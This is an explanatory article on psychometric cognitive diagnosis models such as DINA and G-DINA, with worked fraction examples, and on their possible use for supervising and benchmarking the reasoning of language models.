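# Using psychometric cognitive diagnosis to supervise and assess AI reasoning

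## What cognitive diagnosis and process supervision measure

Cognitive diagnosis models are statistical models from educational testing that use a person's pattern of right and wrong answers to infer which skills the person has, from a list drawn up by the test's designers. Process supervision is a way of training AI models in which developers give feedback on the separate steps of a model's written reasoning, as well as or instead of feedback on its final answer. The two methods developed separately, but the researchers behind both wanted to learn more than a final answer could show. Psychometricians, who work on the statistics of testing, began developing cognitive diagnosis around 1980 to help teachers find out what a student had misunderstood. AI researchers took up process supervision about four decades later to make language models better at mathematics and other work that takes many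 steps.

### One wrong answer

In *Exploring the Logic of Tatsuoka's Rule-Space Model for Test Development and Analysis*, a teaching module for test developers, Gierl, Leighton and Hunka (2000) solve 2 1/2 + 4 2/4 in four steps. They convert the mixed numbers to improper fractions, which gives 5/2 + 18/4, and then rewrite 5/2 as 10/4 so that both fractions have the same denominator. They add the fractions to get 28/4 and divide to get 7.

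In a hypothetical example, Student A converts both numbers correctly, then turns 5/2 into 5/4 by changing the denominator but not the numerator. A then correctly adds 5/4 + 18/4 to get 23/4 and writes it as 5 3/4.

In a total score, A gets zero for this question, the same as for a blank page. A teacher who marks the working line by line can see that the first line is right and the second is wrong. The third is harder to mark because A has added correctly but added the wrong numbers, and the teacher has to decide whether that deserves credit. One marked solution isn't enough to tell whether A misunderstands common denominators or just wrote one careless line, so the teacher needs to see A do other problems.

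Cognitive diagnosis works from those other problems and has its own vocabulary. An *item* is a question or task on a test or benchmark. An *examinee* is the person or AI model answering the items. A *skill* is a named piece of knowledge or procedure that items require, which psychometric papers usually call an attribute. An examinee's *mastery profile* records which skills the examinee has, in the simplest models with a yes or no for each. The *Q-matrix* is a table of zeros and ones showing which skills each item requires. In the constructed example below, the four middle columns are the Q-matrix, and the last two show how Student A and a classmate, Student B, did on a five-item test.

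| Item | Convert to improper fraction | Find common denominator | Add over one denominator | Simplify | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 1/2 + 4 2/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | wrong | wrong |
| 1/5 + 3/5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | right | right |
| 1/2 + 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| Write 3 2/5 as an improper fraction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | right | right |
| Simplify 28/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | right | wrong |

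Both students score three out of five, but A misses the two items that need a common denominator, and B misses the two that need simplifying. This suggests that A has every skill except finding common denominators and B has every skill except simplifying. A cognitive diagnosis model infers skills from answers in the same way, but it estimates probabilities because real students also make careless mistakes and lucky guesses.

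The teacher's line-by-line marks describe one piece of work, while the profile describes the examinee and so can predict answers to new items. On this evidence, A will probably get 2/3 + 1/4 wrong and 2/7 + 3/7 right. The marks can locate a mistake from a single attempt, whereas the profile took five items, but they don't predict the next answer unless someone works out what the mistake had in common with others. Most of what psychometrics could offer AI training, and most of the difficulty in offering it, comes from this difference.

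The profile also depends heavily on who wrote the skill list. For the same mixed-number sum, Gierl and colleagues list four skills: adding, multiplying and dividing whole numbers, and converting mixed numbers. They leave out finding a common denominator, although they name it as a candidate skill for mixed fractions in general. Their shorter list has no column for Student A's trouble. A can multiply but doesn't multiply the top of the fraction, so a model using that list would have to attribute the error to the wrong skill or to chance.

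### From rule space to a general model

Kikumi Tatsuoka published the first influential version of cognitive diagnosis in 1983 under the name *rule space*. She was interested in students who make the same mistake every time because they are following a wrong rule. Tatsuoka (1987), in *Toward an Integration of Item-Response Theory and Cognitive Error Diagnosis*, pointed out that a set of answers shows both how many items a student got right and which ones. Test theory had made good use of the count, but researchers tended to treat unusual patterns of right and wrong answers as noise, even though these patterns often matched what a student would produce by applying a wrong rule consistently.

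One of Tatsuoka's examples concerns borrowing in the subtraction of mixed numbers. Some students take one from the whole number and always add 10 to the numerator, as they would in ordinary column subtraction. For 3 1/10 − 1 3/10 (the numbers here are constructed), this rule turns 3 1/10 into 2 11/10 and gives the correct answer, 1 8/10. For 3 1/5 − 1 3/5, the same rule gives 1 8/5 instead of 1 3/5. If every borrowing item on a test had a denominator of 10, the test would not reveal the error. Her remedy was to choose items so that each predictable wrong rule produces its own pattern of right and wrong answers.

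In the rule space method, experts first break the items into subtasks and write the Q-matrix. From the Q-matrix and known errors, they work out the pattern of answers a student would give by following each rule consistently. The method plots each pattern on a plane, with overall proficiency on one axis and how unusual the pattern is for that proficiency on the other. It then plots a real student's answers and assigns the student to the rule most likely to have produced them, allowing for random slips.

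Tatsuoka later applied the approach to the SAT, the American university admissions test. *Kikumi Tatsuoka* (Teachers College, Columbia University, 2003) describes two students who both scored 500 on the verbal section. Joe had trouble combining material from two passages and reading grammatically complex text. Nancy struggled to apply general background knowledge and to get the overall sense of a passage. Their scores don't show that they would need different help.

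The more common approach to testing, then and now, is *item response theory*. Its models predict answers from a continuous ability and from properties of the items, such as difficulty. The basic version places ability and difficulty on the same scale, and an examinee is more likely to answer an item correctly the further their ability exceeds its difficulty. This works well for ranking people and for comparing people who took different tests. A mastery profile ranks people less finely but provides a list that a teacher can act on.

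Junker and Sijtsma (2001), in *Cognitive Assessment Models With Few Assumptions*, argued that the choice between them depends on what a teacher needs to know about each child, as well as on which fits the data. They used answers from 417 primary-school children. The children saw that one stick was longer than a second and the second longer than a third, and had to work out how the first compared with the third. Other tasks used disks of different sizes and balls of different weights, and some added a third or fourth comparison to remember. A simple item response model fitted the answers well, but a teacher could not learn from it whether a particular child could reason this way about weight, or lost track once there was a third comparison.

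Some item response models include several abilities, which narrows the gap. In the common kind, though, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. That seems wrong for a sum like the one above, where skill at adding cannot supply a missing common denominator. Junker and Sijtsma describe two models in which an examinee normally needs every skill listed for the item. One is the DINA model ("deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate"), which others had studied earlier and which became the standard starting point. It allows for slips, which are wrong answers from examinees who have all the required skills, and guesses, which are right answers from examinees who lack at least one. Its general structure is still the same as that of an item response model, with a mastery profile in place of a continuous ability.

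By the end of the 2000s, psychometricians had so many cognitive diagnosis models that it was unclear which were really different. *The Generalized DINA Model Framework* (de la Torre, 2011) showed that several of them, including DINA, are special cases of a more general model. This model relaxes DINA's assumption that an examinee who lacks one required skill is no more likely to answer an item correctly than one who lacks them all. An analyst can use the framework to compare models item by item instead of choosing one for the whole test.

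Cognitive diagnosis is still not common in schools. In *Curriculum Brain*, Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj (2026) attribute this to the Q-matrix, which experts have mostly had to write by hand, question by question.

### How language models get feedback on their reasoning

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to produce text one fragment at a time, with each fragment depending on everything before it. Given the sum 2 1/2 + 4 2/4, it can answer at once or first write out its working, much as a student would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls models trained to write out their working "reasoning systems" and the working itself "chains of thought". Writing out the steps lets a model break a hard problem into easier ones, but the model also builds on any bad line it writes, as Student A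 did with 5/4.

Developers improve this working largely through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts many problems, and training makes attempts that earn a high reward more likely and those that earn a low reward less likely. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from an automatic check of the result. All major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning aimed at better reasoning, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

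The simplest reward, *outcome feedback*, depends only on the final answer. If a language model produced Student A's solution, it would receive zero reward, with no credit for the correct conversion in the first line and no indication that the error was in the second. Outcome feedback handles the borrowing rule in Tatsuoka's example even worse, because a model following that rule would earn full reward whenever the denominator happened to be 10, and training would strengthen the rule. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) argues more generally that outcome rewards don't guide the reasoning itself, so a model can come to rely on memorized patterns and surface cues.

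Outcome feedback, however, is easy to collect, and it leaves little room for dispute when a problem has one checkable answer. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that even coarse judgments of the final answer can improve mathematical performance materially. Over thousands of attempts, sound reasoning habits lead to right answers more often than unsound ones do, so rewarding right answers tends to reinforce sound habits without anyone having to identify them.

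*Process supervision* gives feedback on the steps of a solution. This feedback usually comes from a second AI model, a *step-level reward model*, which scores each written step. Papers call it a process reward model, or PRM. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with an outcome reward model, which judges only the final answer. A good step-level model would give the first line of A's solution a high score and the second a low one, and training could then discourage the false step without discouraging the sound one. The labels used to train a step-level model may come from human markers or from automatic procedures.

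Developers also use these scores outside training, when a model is solving a problem. The model can write several solutions and keep the one whose steps score best, or drop an unpromising solution before finishing it. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats using the scores in both training and answering as standard.

Step feedback from an inaccurate scorer will give the model more detailed wrong guidance than an incorrect final mark could. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* warns that step feedback can also make training less stable and produce long or unnecessary chains of reasoning unless it is combined with a constraint on the whole solution.

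Step-level scores also don't show which errors are of the same kind, a limit that matters more for the comparison with testing. If a language model makes Student A's mistake in fifty different solutions, a step-level reward model may give the mistake a low score in all fifty, but the scores don't connect these mistakes unless someone adds a label for the kind of error. Cognitive diagnosis in its simplest form could identify the common weakness, but it uses only the answers, so it cannot locate the line where any one solution went wrong.

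### What a benchmark score leaves out

Language models are also tested with *benchmarks*. A benchmark is a fixed collection of items with a scoring rule, which lets developers and outside researchers compare models on the same work. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. The *benchmark score* is usually the percentage of items a model gets right. It has the same weakness as a student's total score, because two models with equal scores may fail on quite different things.

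A more elaborate statistical model has the same problem if it still produces only one number. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) observes that an analysis giving each AI model a single ability cannot detect whether that ability combines several separate ones, whose importance may vary by subject. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, propose mastery profiles instead. These are difficult to use at scale. Each added skill doubles the number of possible profiles, so twenty skills allow more than a million, and filling in a Q-matrix by hand for thousands of questions is laborious.

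Benchmarks have other defects that mastery profiles can't fix. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform on tests and how they perform in real use. This gap exists partly because some models' training data included the test questions. A mastery profile fitted to memorized answers would give a detailed but incorrect account of a model's skills.

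### Three open questions

Diagnosis might improve step-level rewards by identifying the missing skill as well as the location of the error. Fifty scattered failures could then point to one skill to practise. The extra information would have to be accurate enough, and easy enough to produce, to be more useful than giving the model more problems with checkable answers.

A skill profile makes a capability evaluation more informative if it gives a developer or regulator information that the overall score and the ordinary subject scores do not, and if its predictions hold up on items the model has not seen. A long list of skills that all rise and fall together would add nothing to the total score.

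Cognitive diagnosis models rest on assumptions that can fail for AI. Psychometricians built them for people, usually many unrelated people who each answer an item once and whose skills stay roughly fixed during the test. Language models are often derived from the same parent model, and one model may answer the same item correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. The skill lists come from studying how people solve problems, but a language model might break the problems down differently, and its written steps may not show how it reached the answer. An analyst can repair some of these failures with a better diagnostic model or a better test, but others would make the skill profile meaningless.

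## How the DINA model infers skills from right and wrong answers

Student A's missing skill was easy to spot in the fraction test because A's two wrong answers matched one column of the Q-matrix exactly. Most answer sheets don't match so neatly, because students slip and guess. The DINA model starts from the answers that each mastery profile would produce without slips or guesses, and then adds a chance of slipping and a chance of guessing.

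### The ideal response

For any profile and item, the *ideal response* is 1 if the examinee has every skill the item requires and 0 if even one is missing. Psychometricians usually write it as η (eta). For each skill, let α be 1 if the examinee has the skill and 0 if not, and let q be the item's entry for that skill in the Q-matrix. Then:

η = 1 if α ≥ q for every skill, and η = 0 otherwise.

The condition fails only where q is 1 and α is 0, meaning the item requires a skill the examinee lacks. Skills the item doesn't require don't affect the condition.

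The probability of a right answer then depends on two numbers that belong to the item, its slip probability s and its guess probability g:

P(right) = 1 − s if η = 1, and P(right) = g if η = 0.

Researchers often write both cases as (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η). One exponent is always 1 and the other 0, so the formula gives the same two values.

This rule is strict because g is the same no matter how many required skills an examinee lacks. Analysts also require 1 − s to be larger than g. Otherwise examinees with the skills would do worse than those without them, and the labels "has the skill" and "lacks the skill" could switch.

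In this model, guesses include blind guesses and right answers reached by a wrong rule, like those Tatsuoka's students got by always adding 10 when they borrowed. A common measure of how well an item separates examinees who have the skills from those who don't is 1 − s − g, the difference between the two groups' chances of answering correctly. Sorrel et al. (2023) give two examples from a well-known set of fraction problems. One item has a slip rate of 0.25 and a guess rate of 0.29, so the difference is 0.46. The other has a slip rate of 0.04 and a guess rate of 0.13, so the difference is 0.83, and an answer to it is much stronger evidence of whether the examinee has the skills.

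### From answers to a mastery profile

Suppose a test has three items and covers two skills, A and B. Item 1 requires A, item 2 requires B, and item 3 requires both. Every item has a slip probability of s = 0.1 and a guessing probability of g = 0.2. The two skills give four possible profiles, which we treat as equally likely before seeing any answers. A student gets items 1 and 3 right and item 2 wrong.

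No profile fits these answers perfectly. The student could have both skills and have slipped on item 2, or have only skill A and have guessed on item 3. To compare these explanations, the model computes the probability of the three answers under each profile by multiplying the probabilities of the separate answers. This is valid only under *local independence*, the assumption that answers to different items are statistically unrelated once we know the profile.

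| Profile | Item 1 right | Item 2 wrong | Item 3 right | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.032 | 0.12 |
| A only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.144 | 0.55 |
| B only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Both skills | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.31 |

Each row's *likelihood* is the product of its three probabilities. The *posterior* is the probability of the profile given the answers. By Bayes' rule, it equals the profile's starting probability times its likelihood, divided by the sum of those products over all the profiles. The starting probabilities are equal here, so they cancel, and each posterior is the likelihood divided by 0.261, the total of the likelihood column.

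The probability that the student has a skill is the sum of the probabilities of the profiles that include it. This gives 0.55 + 0.31 = 0.86 for skill A and 0.02 + 0.31 = 0.33 for skill B. The student probably has A and probably lacks B, but the conclusion about B is much less certain than a simple yes or no would suggest.

The probability that the student has skill B is below one half, even though the student got one of the two B items right, because the wrong answer on item 2 is stronger evidence than the right answer on item 3. With these slip and guess rates, a right answer is 4.5 times as likely from someone with the required skills as from someone without them (0.9 against 0.2), while a wrong answer is 8 times as likely from someone without them (0.8 against 0.1). A higher slip rate would weaken the evidence from the wrong answer.

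The result also depends on the starting probabilities. Suppose instead that half of all students have both skills and the rest are split equally among the other three profiles. Given the same three answers, the probability that the student has skill B is then 0.58. Analysts normally estimate the starting probabilities from the whole group's answers, so a student's diagnosis depends partly on who else took the test. Using more items per skill would reduce the group's influence.

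### Estimating the slip and guess rates

The example took s and g as known, but in practice an analyst has only the answers and the Q-matrix. We need to know who has the required skills to estimate an item's slip rate, and we need the slip rate to work out who has those skills. The usual solution is *expectation-maximization*, which alternates between estimating the two. *DINA Model and Parameter Estimation* (de la Torre, 2009) is a tutorial on using it for DINA. R's DINA function uses de la Torre's version, according to RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistical language R.

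The analyst starts with rough values for every item's s and g and for the share of examinees who have each profile. In the expectation step, the program computes a table like the one above for every examinee. It divides each examinee among the profiles instead of assigning them to one, so the student in the example counts as 0.31 of a person with both skills and 0.69 of a person who lacks at least one.

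In the maximization step, the program adds up these fractions over all the examinees and calculates new rates for each item:

- new s = wrong answers from examinees with all the required skills ÷ number of such examinees
- new g = right answers from examinees missing a required skill ÷ number of such examinees

Suppose that, in a class of 200, the fractions for item 3 add up to 80 students with both skills and 120 lacking at least one. If the 80 account for 12 wrong answers, the new slip rate is 12/80, or 0.15. If the 120 account for 18 right answers, the new guess rate is 18/120, also 0.15. The new share for each profile is its average posterior probability across the class. The program then returns to the expectation step with the new values and stops when another round hardly changes them.

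The procedure is designed to maximize the probability of all the observed answers, known as the *marginal likelihood*. For one examinee, this is each profile's share times its likelihood, summed over all profiles. For the student above, it is 0.261 × 1/4, or about 0.065. The program multiplies these probabilities across examinees. No round of the procedure can lower the marginal likelihood, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is better than those nearby without being the best overall, so careful analysts run it from several starting points.

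### When one skill is enough, or partly enough

DINA suits tasks that require several skills together, such as the mixed-number sum. Liu and colleagues chose it for analysing language models on mathematics problems because a solution with many steps often depends on having several skills at once. Other problems can be solved with any one of several skills. For example, to find two consecutive whole numbers whose product is 42, a solver can either set up a quadratic equation or try numbers until they reach 6 and 7.

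The DINO model ("deterministic inputs, noisy 'or' gate") covers that situation. It keeps the same s and g but sets the ideal response to 1 if the examinee has at least one of the listed skills. Templin and Henson introduced it in 2006 in work on psychological disorders, where any one of several conditions might produce the same symptom. If we swap having a skill with lacking it, and right answers with wrong ones, DINA becomes DINO and vice versa.

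The generalized model that de la Torre published in 2011, G-DINA, gives each combination of the required skills its own probability of success. For an item that requires A and B, one can write it as

P(right) = λ₀ + λ_A α_A + λ_B α_B + λ_AB α_A α_B

where λ₀ is the chance of success with neither skill, λ_A and λ_B are what each skill adds alone, and λ_AB is the extra effect of having both. DINA is the special case in which λ_A and λ_B are zero.

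The next table shows item 3 of the constructed test under all three models. The G-DINA values are one possible choice, with λ₀ = 0.1, λ_A = 0.4, λ_B = 0.1 and λ_AB = 0.3. The last column shows the probability that the same student has skill B after the same three answers.

| Model for item 3 | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Posterior for skill B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINA | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
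| DINO | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.13 |
| G-DINA | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

Under DINO, the right answer to item 3 is no longer evidence that the student has B, because A alone would have been enough. The choice of model can therefore change a diagnosis even when the answers and the Q-matrix stay the same.

G-DINA suits tasks where having some of the required skills improves an examinee's chance of answering correctly, such as a multiple-choice question where one skill rules out two of the four options. But it needs more data than DINA. For an item that requires five skills, DINA estimates two probabilities, while G-DINA estimates 32, one for each combination of the skills. Unless the sample is large, few examinees will have some of those combinations, and the estimates for them will be poor.

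None of these models naturally describes a common kind of reasoning problem, one that can be solved by either of two methods that each need several skills. DINO can express "A or B" but not "(A and B) or (C and D)". G-DINA could fit the resulting probabilities if the Q-matrix listed all four skills, but the item would need 16 parameters. *Model Evaluation and Multiple Strategies in Cognitive Diagnosis* (de la Torre and Douglas, 2008) extends DINA to allow more than one strategy directly.

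Analysts can fit both a strict model and a general one and check whether the general one fits better. *Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024) did this with physics tests and kept DINA because the fit gave no reason to use G-DINA. Sample size can also decide the choice of model. In *A Statistical Framework for Dynamic Cognitive Diagnosis in Digital Learning Environments*, Ma, Ushakova and colleagues (2025) studied children using reading software and picked DINA partly because it needs fewer examinees for accurate estimates. That is a good practical reason, but it doesn't support DINA's assumption that a child who lacks one skill does no better than a child who lacks them all.

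### Tests that cannot settle the answer

For some Q-matrices, the estimates remain ambiguous however many examinees take the test, because different combinations of slip rates, guess rates and profile shares predict exactly the same distribution of answers. The model is *identifiable* if only one combination could produce the expected distribution.

Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, of the DINA model, proved exactly which Q-matrices make DINA identifiable. A Q-matrix must meet three conditions:

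- Each skill has at least one item that requires that skill and nothing else.
- At least three items require each skill.
- If we set aside one single-skill item for each skill, no two skills have identical columns in the rows that remain.

These conditions depend only on the Q-matrix, so a designer can check them before anyone takes the test. DINA is a special case of G-DINA, so G-DINA also requires these conditions, though they may not be sufficient.

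The fraction test that Students A and B took fails the first condition. Two of its items require finding a common denominator, but both also require adding. Student A could add, so the test could show whether A was able to find a common denominator. For a student who can't add, the ideal response to both items is 0 whether or not the student can find a common denominator, and testing more students would not resolve this.

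The constructed three-item test meets the first condition but not the other two. Only two items require each skill, and without items 1 and 2, the one remaining row has a 1 for both skills, so the columns are identical. Three right-or-wrong answers can form eight patterns, whose probabilities add up to 1, so the data can supply at most seven independent numbers. But the model has nine unknowns: three slip rates, three guess rates and three profile shares (the fourth follows from the others). We could diagnose the student only because the example supplied s and g in advance. Adding one more item for A alone and one more for B alone would fix the test, bringing it to five items, the minimum for two skills.

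Adding more items is not always enough. Gu and Xu simulated a ten-item test in which one item required only the first skill, one required only the second, and the other eight required both. Those eight items separate people who have both skills from everyone else, but only the two single-skill items help show which skills the others lack. With 100,000 simulated examinees and a true guess rate of 0.2 on every item, one solution estimated the guess rates of the single-skill items at 0.199 and 0.201, while another estimated them at 0.321 and 0.046. Both solutions fitted the data equally well to the last reported decimal place.

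An analyst who ran the estimation once would get one of these solutions and could not tell from the quality of the fit that others existed. This is a good reason to check the Q-matrix first.

### Why long skill lists are costly

Ordinary expectation-maximization fills in a row for every possible profile of every examinee in each round. With K skills there are 2^K profiles, so each examinee needs 256 rows for eight skills and 32,768 for fifteen. Liu and colleagues consider this infeasible for twenty or more skills, which they think a detailed evaluation of language models often needs.

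Better algorithms can avoid much of the work. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Gibbs Sampling Algorithm for Cognitive Diagnosis Models with Many Attributes*, estimated the model with a sampling method that repeatedly draws plausible profiles for each examinee. Drawing a whole profile at once requires weighing every possible profile. Their method draws one skill at a time while holding the others fixed, so the work grows with the number of skills rather than the number of profiles. For 1,000 simulated examinees and 30 items, their own program for drawing whole profiles took 10 seconds with three skills and 84 seconds with seven. Drawing one skill at a time took 10 seconds with three skills, 11 with seven and 20 with fifteen.

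A faster method doesn't solve the other problem with a long skill list, which is that the same number of answers provides less evidence about each skill. Those simulations always used 30 items, with slip and guess rates of 0.2. When all profiles were equally common, the faster method classified individual skills correctly 97% of the time with three skills, 93% with seven and, at its best setting, 84% with fifteen. With fifteen skills, only 56% of the estimated profiles had two or fewer errors. A developer who wants a profile with many skills needs a much longer test as well as a faster program.

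The number of profile shares also grows with the number of skills. With eight skills there are 255 to estimate, which is difficult with only a few hundred examinees. Zhan, Jiao and Man (2017) describe a common shortcut in *Using JAGS for Bayesian Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling*, which is to bring a continuous general ability back into the model. Examinees with more of this ability are more likely to have each skill. Two numbers per skill describe the relationship, so eight skills need only 16. The shortcut assumes that one general ability accounts for how skills go together, so it would poorly describe an unusual group of examinees with strong advanced skills and weak basic ones.

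### The fraction-subtraction data

The classic application uses data from Tatsuoka's work on fractions. In it, 536 middle-school students answered 20 subtraction problems, from 6/7 − 4/7 to 4 − 1 4/3. The Q-matrix that most later studies use lists eight skills:

1. convert a whole number to a fraction
2. separate a whole number from a fraction
3. simplify before subtracting
4. find a common denominator
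5. borrow from the whole-number part
6. borrow within a column to subtract the numerators
7. subtract numerators
8. reduce the answer to simplest form

There is also a shorter version with 15 of the items and five skills. Zhan and colleagues fitted DINA to it and estimated that about 35% of the students had all five skills. Their estimates for four of the items show how much the slip and guess rates can vary:

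| Item | Slip | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 − 3/8 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| 6/7 − 4/7 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 3 7/8 − 2 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 4 1/3 − 2 4/3 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Hardly anyone without the required skill got 3/4 − 3/8 right, but more than a quarter of the students who supposedly had it got the item wrong. The five-skill Q-matrix requires the same single skill for this item as for 6/7 − 4/7, although only 3/4 − 3/8 needs a common denominator. Many of these "slips" are therefore more likely to have come from students who could subtract fractions but couldn't find a common denominator than from carelessness on such a short problem. The Q-matrix doesn't list finding a common denominator as a separate skill, and an error like this can make students look careless.

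Half-learned skills could also inflate the slip rates. *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2022) refitted the 20-item data with a version of DINA that allows degrees of mastery. The estimated slip rates fell on every item, and the guess rates fell on all but one. For 4 1/3 − 1 5/3, the slip rate dropped from 16% to 9%. This fits the idea that some students had partly learned a skill, though a more flexible model often produces lower slip rates even when partial learning isn't the cause.

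The evidence on DINA's strict rule is mixed. Zhan and colleagues also tried a model in which each missing skill lowers the chance of success by its own factor. It fitted the 15-item data better than DINA did on two indices that penalize extra parameters. For the 20-item data, *Learning Attribute Patterns in High-Dimensional Structured Latent Attribute Models* (2019) reported, like earlier work, that a model with only two probabilities per item, as in DINA, fitted best. The item and skill lists differ, so neither result refutes the other.

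The more serious difficulty is that the 20 items can't distinguish all 256 possible profiles of the eight skills. The DINA model predicts the same answers for profiles with the same ideal responses. Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying (2013), in *Non-identifiability, Equivalence Classes, and Attribute-Specific Classification*, found only 58 different sets of ideal responses among the 256 profiles.

This happens because every item in the Q-matrix except 3 7/8 − 2 requires subtracting numerators, and that one requires separating a whole number from a fraction. Students who lack both skills have an ideal response of 0 on all 20 items, whichever of the other six skills they have. Those six skills can combine in 64 ways, so 64 profiles end up in one group. Zhang and colleagues estimated that about 15% of the students belonged to it.

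When a student in this group gets everything wrong, the model still reports a probability for each of the other six skills, but those probabilities come from its assumptions about the population, not from the student's work. In one variant of DINA that treats the skills as unrelated, students who scored zero appeared to have nearly every skill except subtracting numerators. A teacher who relied on that report would skip lessons these students needed.

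Zhang and colleagues proposed leaving a student unclassified on a skill when the test is uninformative about whether that student has it. In a simulation with three skills, ordinary DINA misclassified between 19% and 44% of examinees on the worst-measured skill, depending on the run. Their method reduced the error rate to 4% but left 56% of examinees unclassified on that skill. On the fraction data, they estimated that the test could measure the skill of simplifying before subtracting for only about 48% of the students.

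A better test would include an item for each skill alone, but some skills are hard to isolate, such as borrowing without subtraction. Zhang and colleagues suggest pairing such a skill with basic ones that most examinees have, because the test then loses information about the skill only when an examinee lacks one of the basic ones.

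## Deciding which skills each task requires

The calculations so far used a given Q-matrix, but someone has to write it. Each zero or one in it is a claim about how examinees solve a particular problem.

### Experts and students thinking aloud

Experts usually agree on a list of skills for the subject, then work through the items and mark which skills each item needs. Several experts may do the marking separately and then discuss the entries they disagree on. Experts don't always solve a problem the way a learner does, so researchers also ask students to *think aloud*, or say what they are doing as they work.

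*Beyond retrofitting*, a study of a reading test, illustrates how much the skills assigned to each item can change. The test's developer had intended each item to measure one skill. After listening to students and consulting experts, the researchers moved four of the nine items in the fast-reading section to a separate skill, search reading. They also assigned a second skill to some later items. For example, one item meant to test the main idea of a passage also required understanding its details, and one about details also required an inference.

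### What one wrong entry does

Suppose an item requires both skill A and skill B, with a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2. Of 400 students, 100 have both skills, 100 have only A, 100 have only B and 100 have neither. For simplicity, assume we already know from other items which skills each student has. We would expect 90 right answers from the first group and 20 from each of the others.

If the expert leaves out B, the DINA model treats all 200 students with A as fully prepared. Only 110 of them answered correctly, so the estimated slip rate is 90/200, or 0.45. The guess rate is still 0.2, because 40 of the 200 students without A answered correctly.

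Now suppose the expert lists both skills and a third, C, which half of each group has but the item doesn't need. Only 50 students have all three skills, and 45 of them answered correctly, so the slip rate is still 0.1. The other 350 include 50 students who have A and B but not C, and most of these 50 answered correctly. The 350 gave 105 right answers in total, which raises the estimated guess rate to 0.3.

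| Skills listed for the item | Estimated slip | Estimated guess |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (correct) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A only | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| A, B and C | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Rupp and Templin (2008), in *The effects of Q-Matrix misspecification on parameter estimates and classification accuracy*, found the same pattern when they changed one entry for each item on a test of four skills. Leaving out a skill inflated the item's slip rate, and adding one inflated its guess rate. Their changes also removed some combinations of skills from the Q-matrix, and the model often misclassified examinees whose profiles contained those combinations.

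In the constructed case, suppose a student lacks B and has a 0.5 probability of having A before this item. With the correct Q-matrix, a wrong answer doesn't change that probability, because a student without B will probably get the item wrong whether or not they have A. If the Q-matrix omits B, a wrong answer counts as evidence against A and lowers the probability to 0.36. Three wrong answers on such items would lower it to 0.15. A student who has A but not B has about an even chance of getting all three wrong, and would then be misclassified as lacking A and sent to practise a skill they already have.

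A superfluous entry can have the opposite effect. If an item is wrongly listed as requiring C, a right answer from a student who has A and B would raise the probability that the student has C from 0.5 to 0.75.

### Checking the entries against answers

An unusually high slip rate is therefore a reason to check whether a task's skill list is missing a skill, and a high guess rate is a reason to check for an unnecessary one. Neither rate proves that the list is wrong, because half-learned skills also raise slip rates, as the fraction data suggested, and a solution method that the experts overlooked raises guess rates.

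Validation methods compare alternative skill lists for the same item. De la Torre and Chiu's 2016 method groups examinees by which of the listed skills they have and measures how much the success rate varies between groups. In the constructed case, listing A alone gives groups with success rates of 0.55 and 0.2, a variance of 0.031. Listing A and B raises the variance to 0.092, and adding C does not change it. The method selects the shortest list that accounts for nearly all the variance, which here is A and B.

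Researchers normally treat the output as suggestions. In *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026), experts wrote Q-matrices for three physics tests, fitted DINA to students' answers and reviewed the changes the program proposed. They changed 20 of 754 entries (2.7%), and the paper presents this as support for the original coding. The support is fairly weak because all three coders had to agree on a change.

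The Q-matrix, like slip and guess rates, may not be identifiable from answers alone, as *Theory of self-learning Q-matrix* (2010) points out. For example, if every student who can borrow can also subtract, a Q-matrix that lists both skills for a borrowing item predicts the same answers as one that lists only borrowing. The answers also don't show what skill a column represents, so someone still has to read the items to name it.

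### Letting AI models' answers revise the skill list

Fan, Bialo and Li (2026), in *The Use of AI Tools to Develop and Validate Q-Matrices*, tested whether language models can write a Q-matrix. They gave several models the training materials that human experts had used for a reading test, then measured agreement with the test's validated Q-matrix by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.63, higher than any of the human experts. Agreement was lower when they repeated the exercise eight months later with newer versions, so newer models may not be better at this task.

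It is sensible to have a language model propose the entries and then check them against examinees' answers. *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (2026) does this with students' answers, using a neural-network version of a cognitive diagnosis model for the check. Liu and colleagues do something similar with AI models as the examinees, using the right and wrong answers of 2,765 language models to 903 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics.

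They first converted each question and its reference solution into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. A clustering program then sorted the problems into 28 groups of at least ten, with a heavy penalty for groups that mixed MATH's seven official question types. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, summarized the skill common to each group, and the researchers compared its summaries with keywords from the problems. The resulting reference Q-matrix assigns exactly one skill to each problem.

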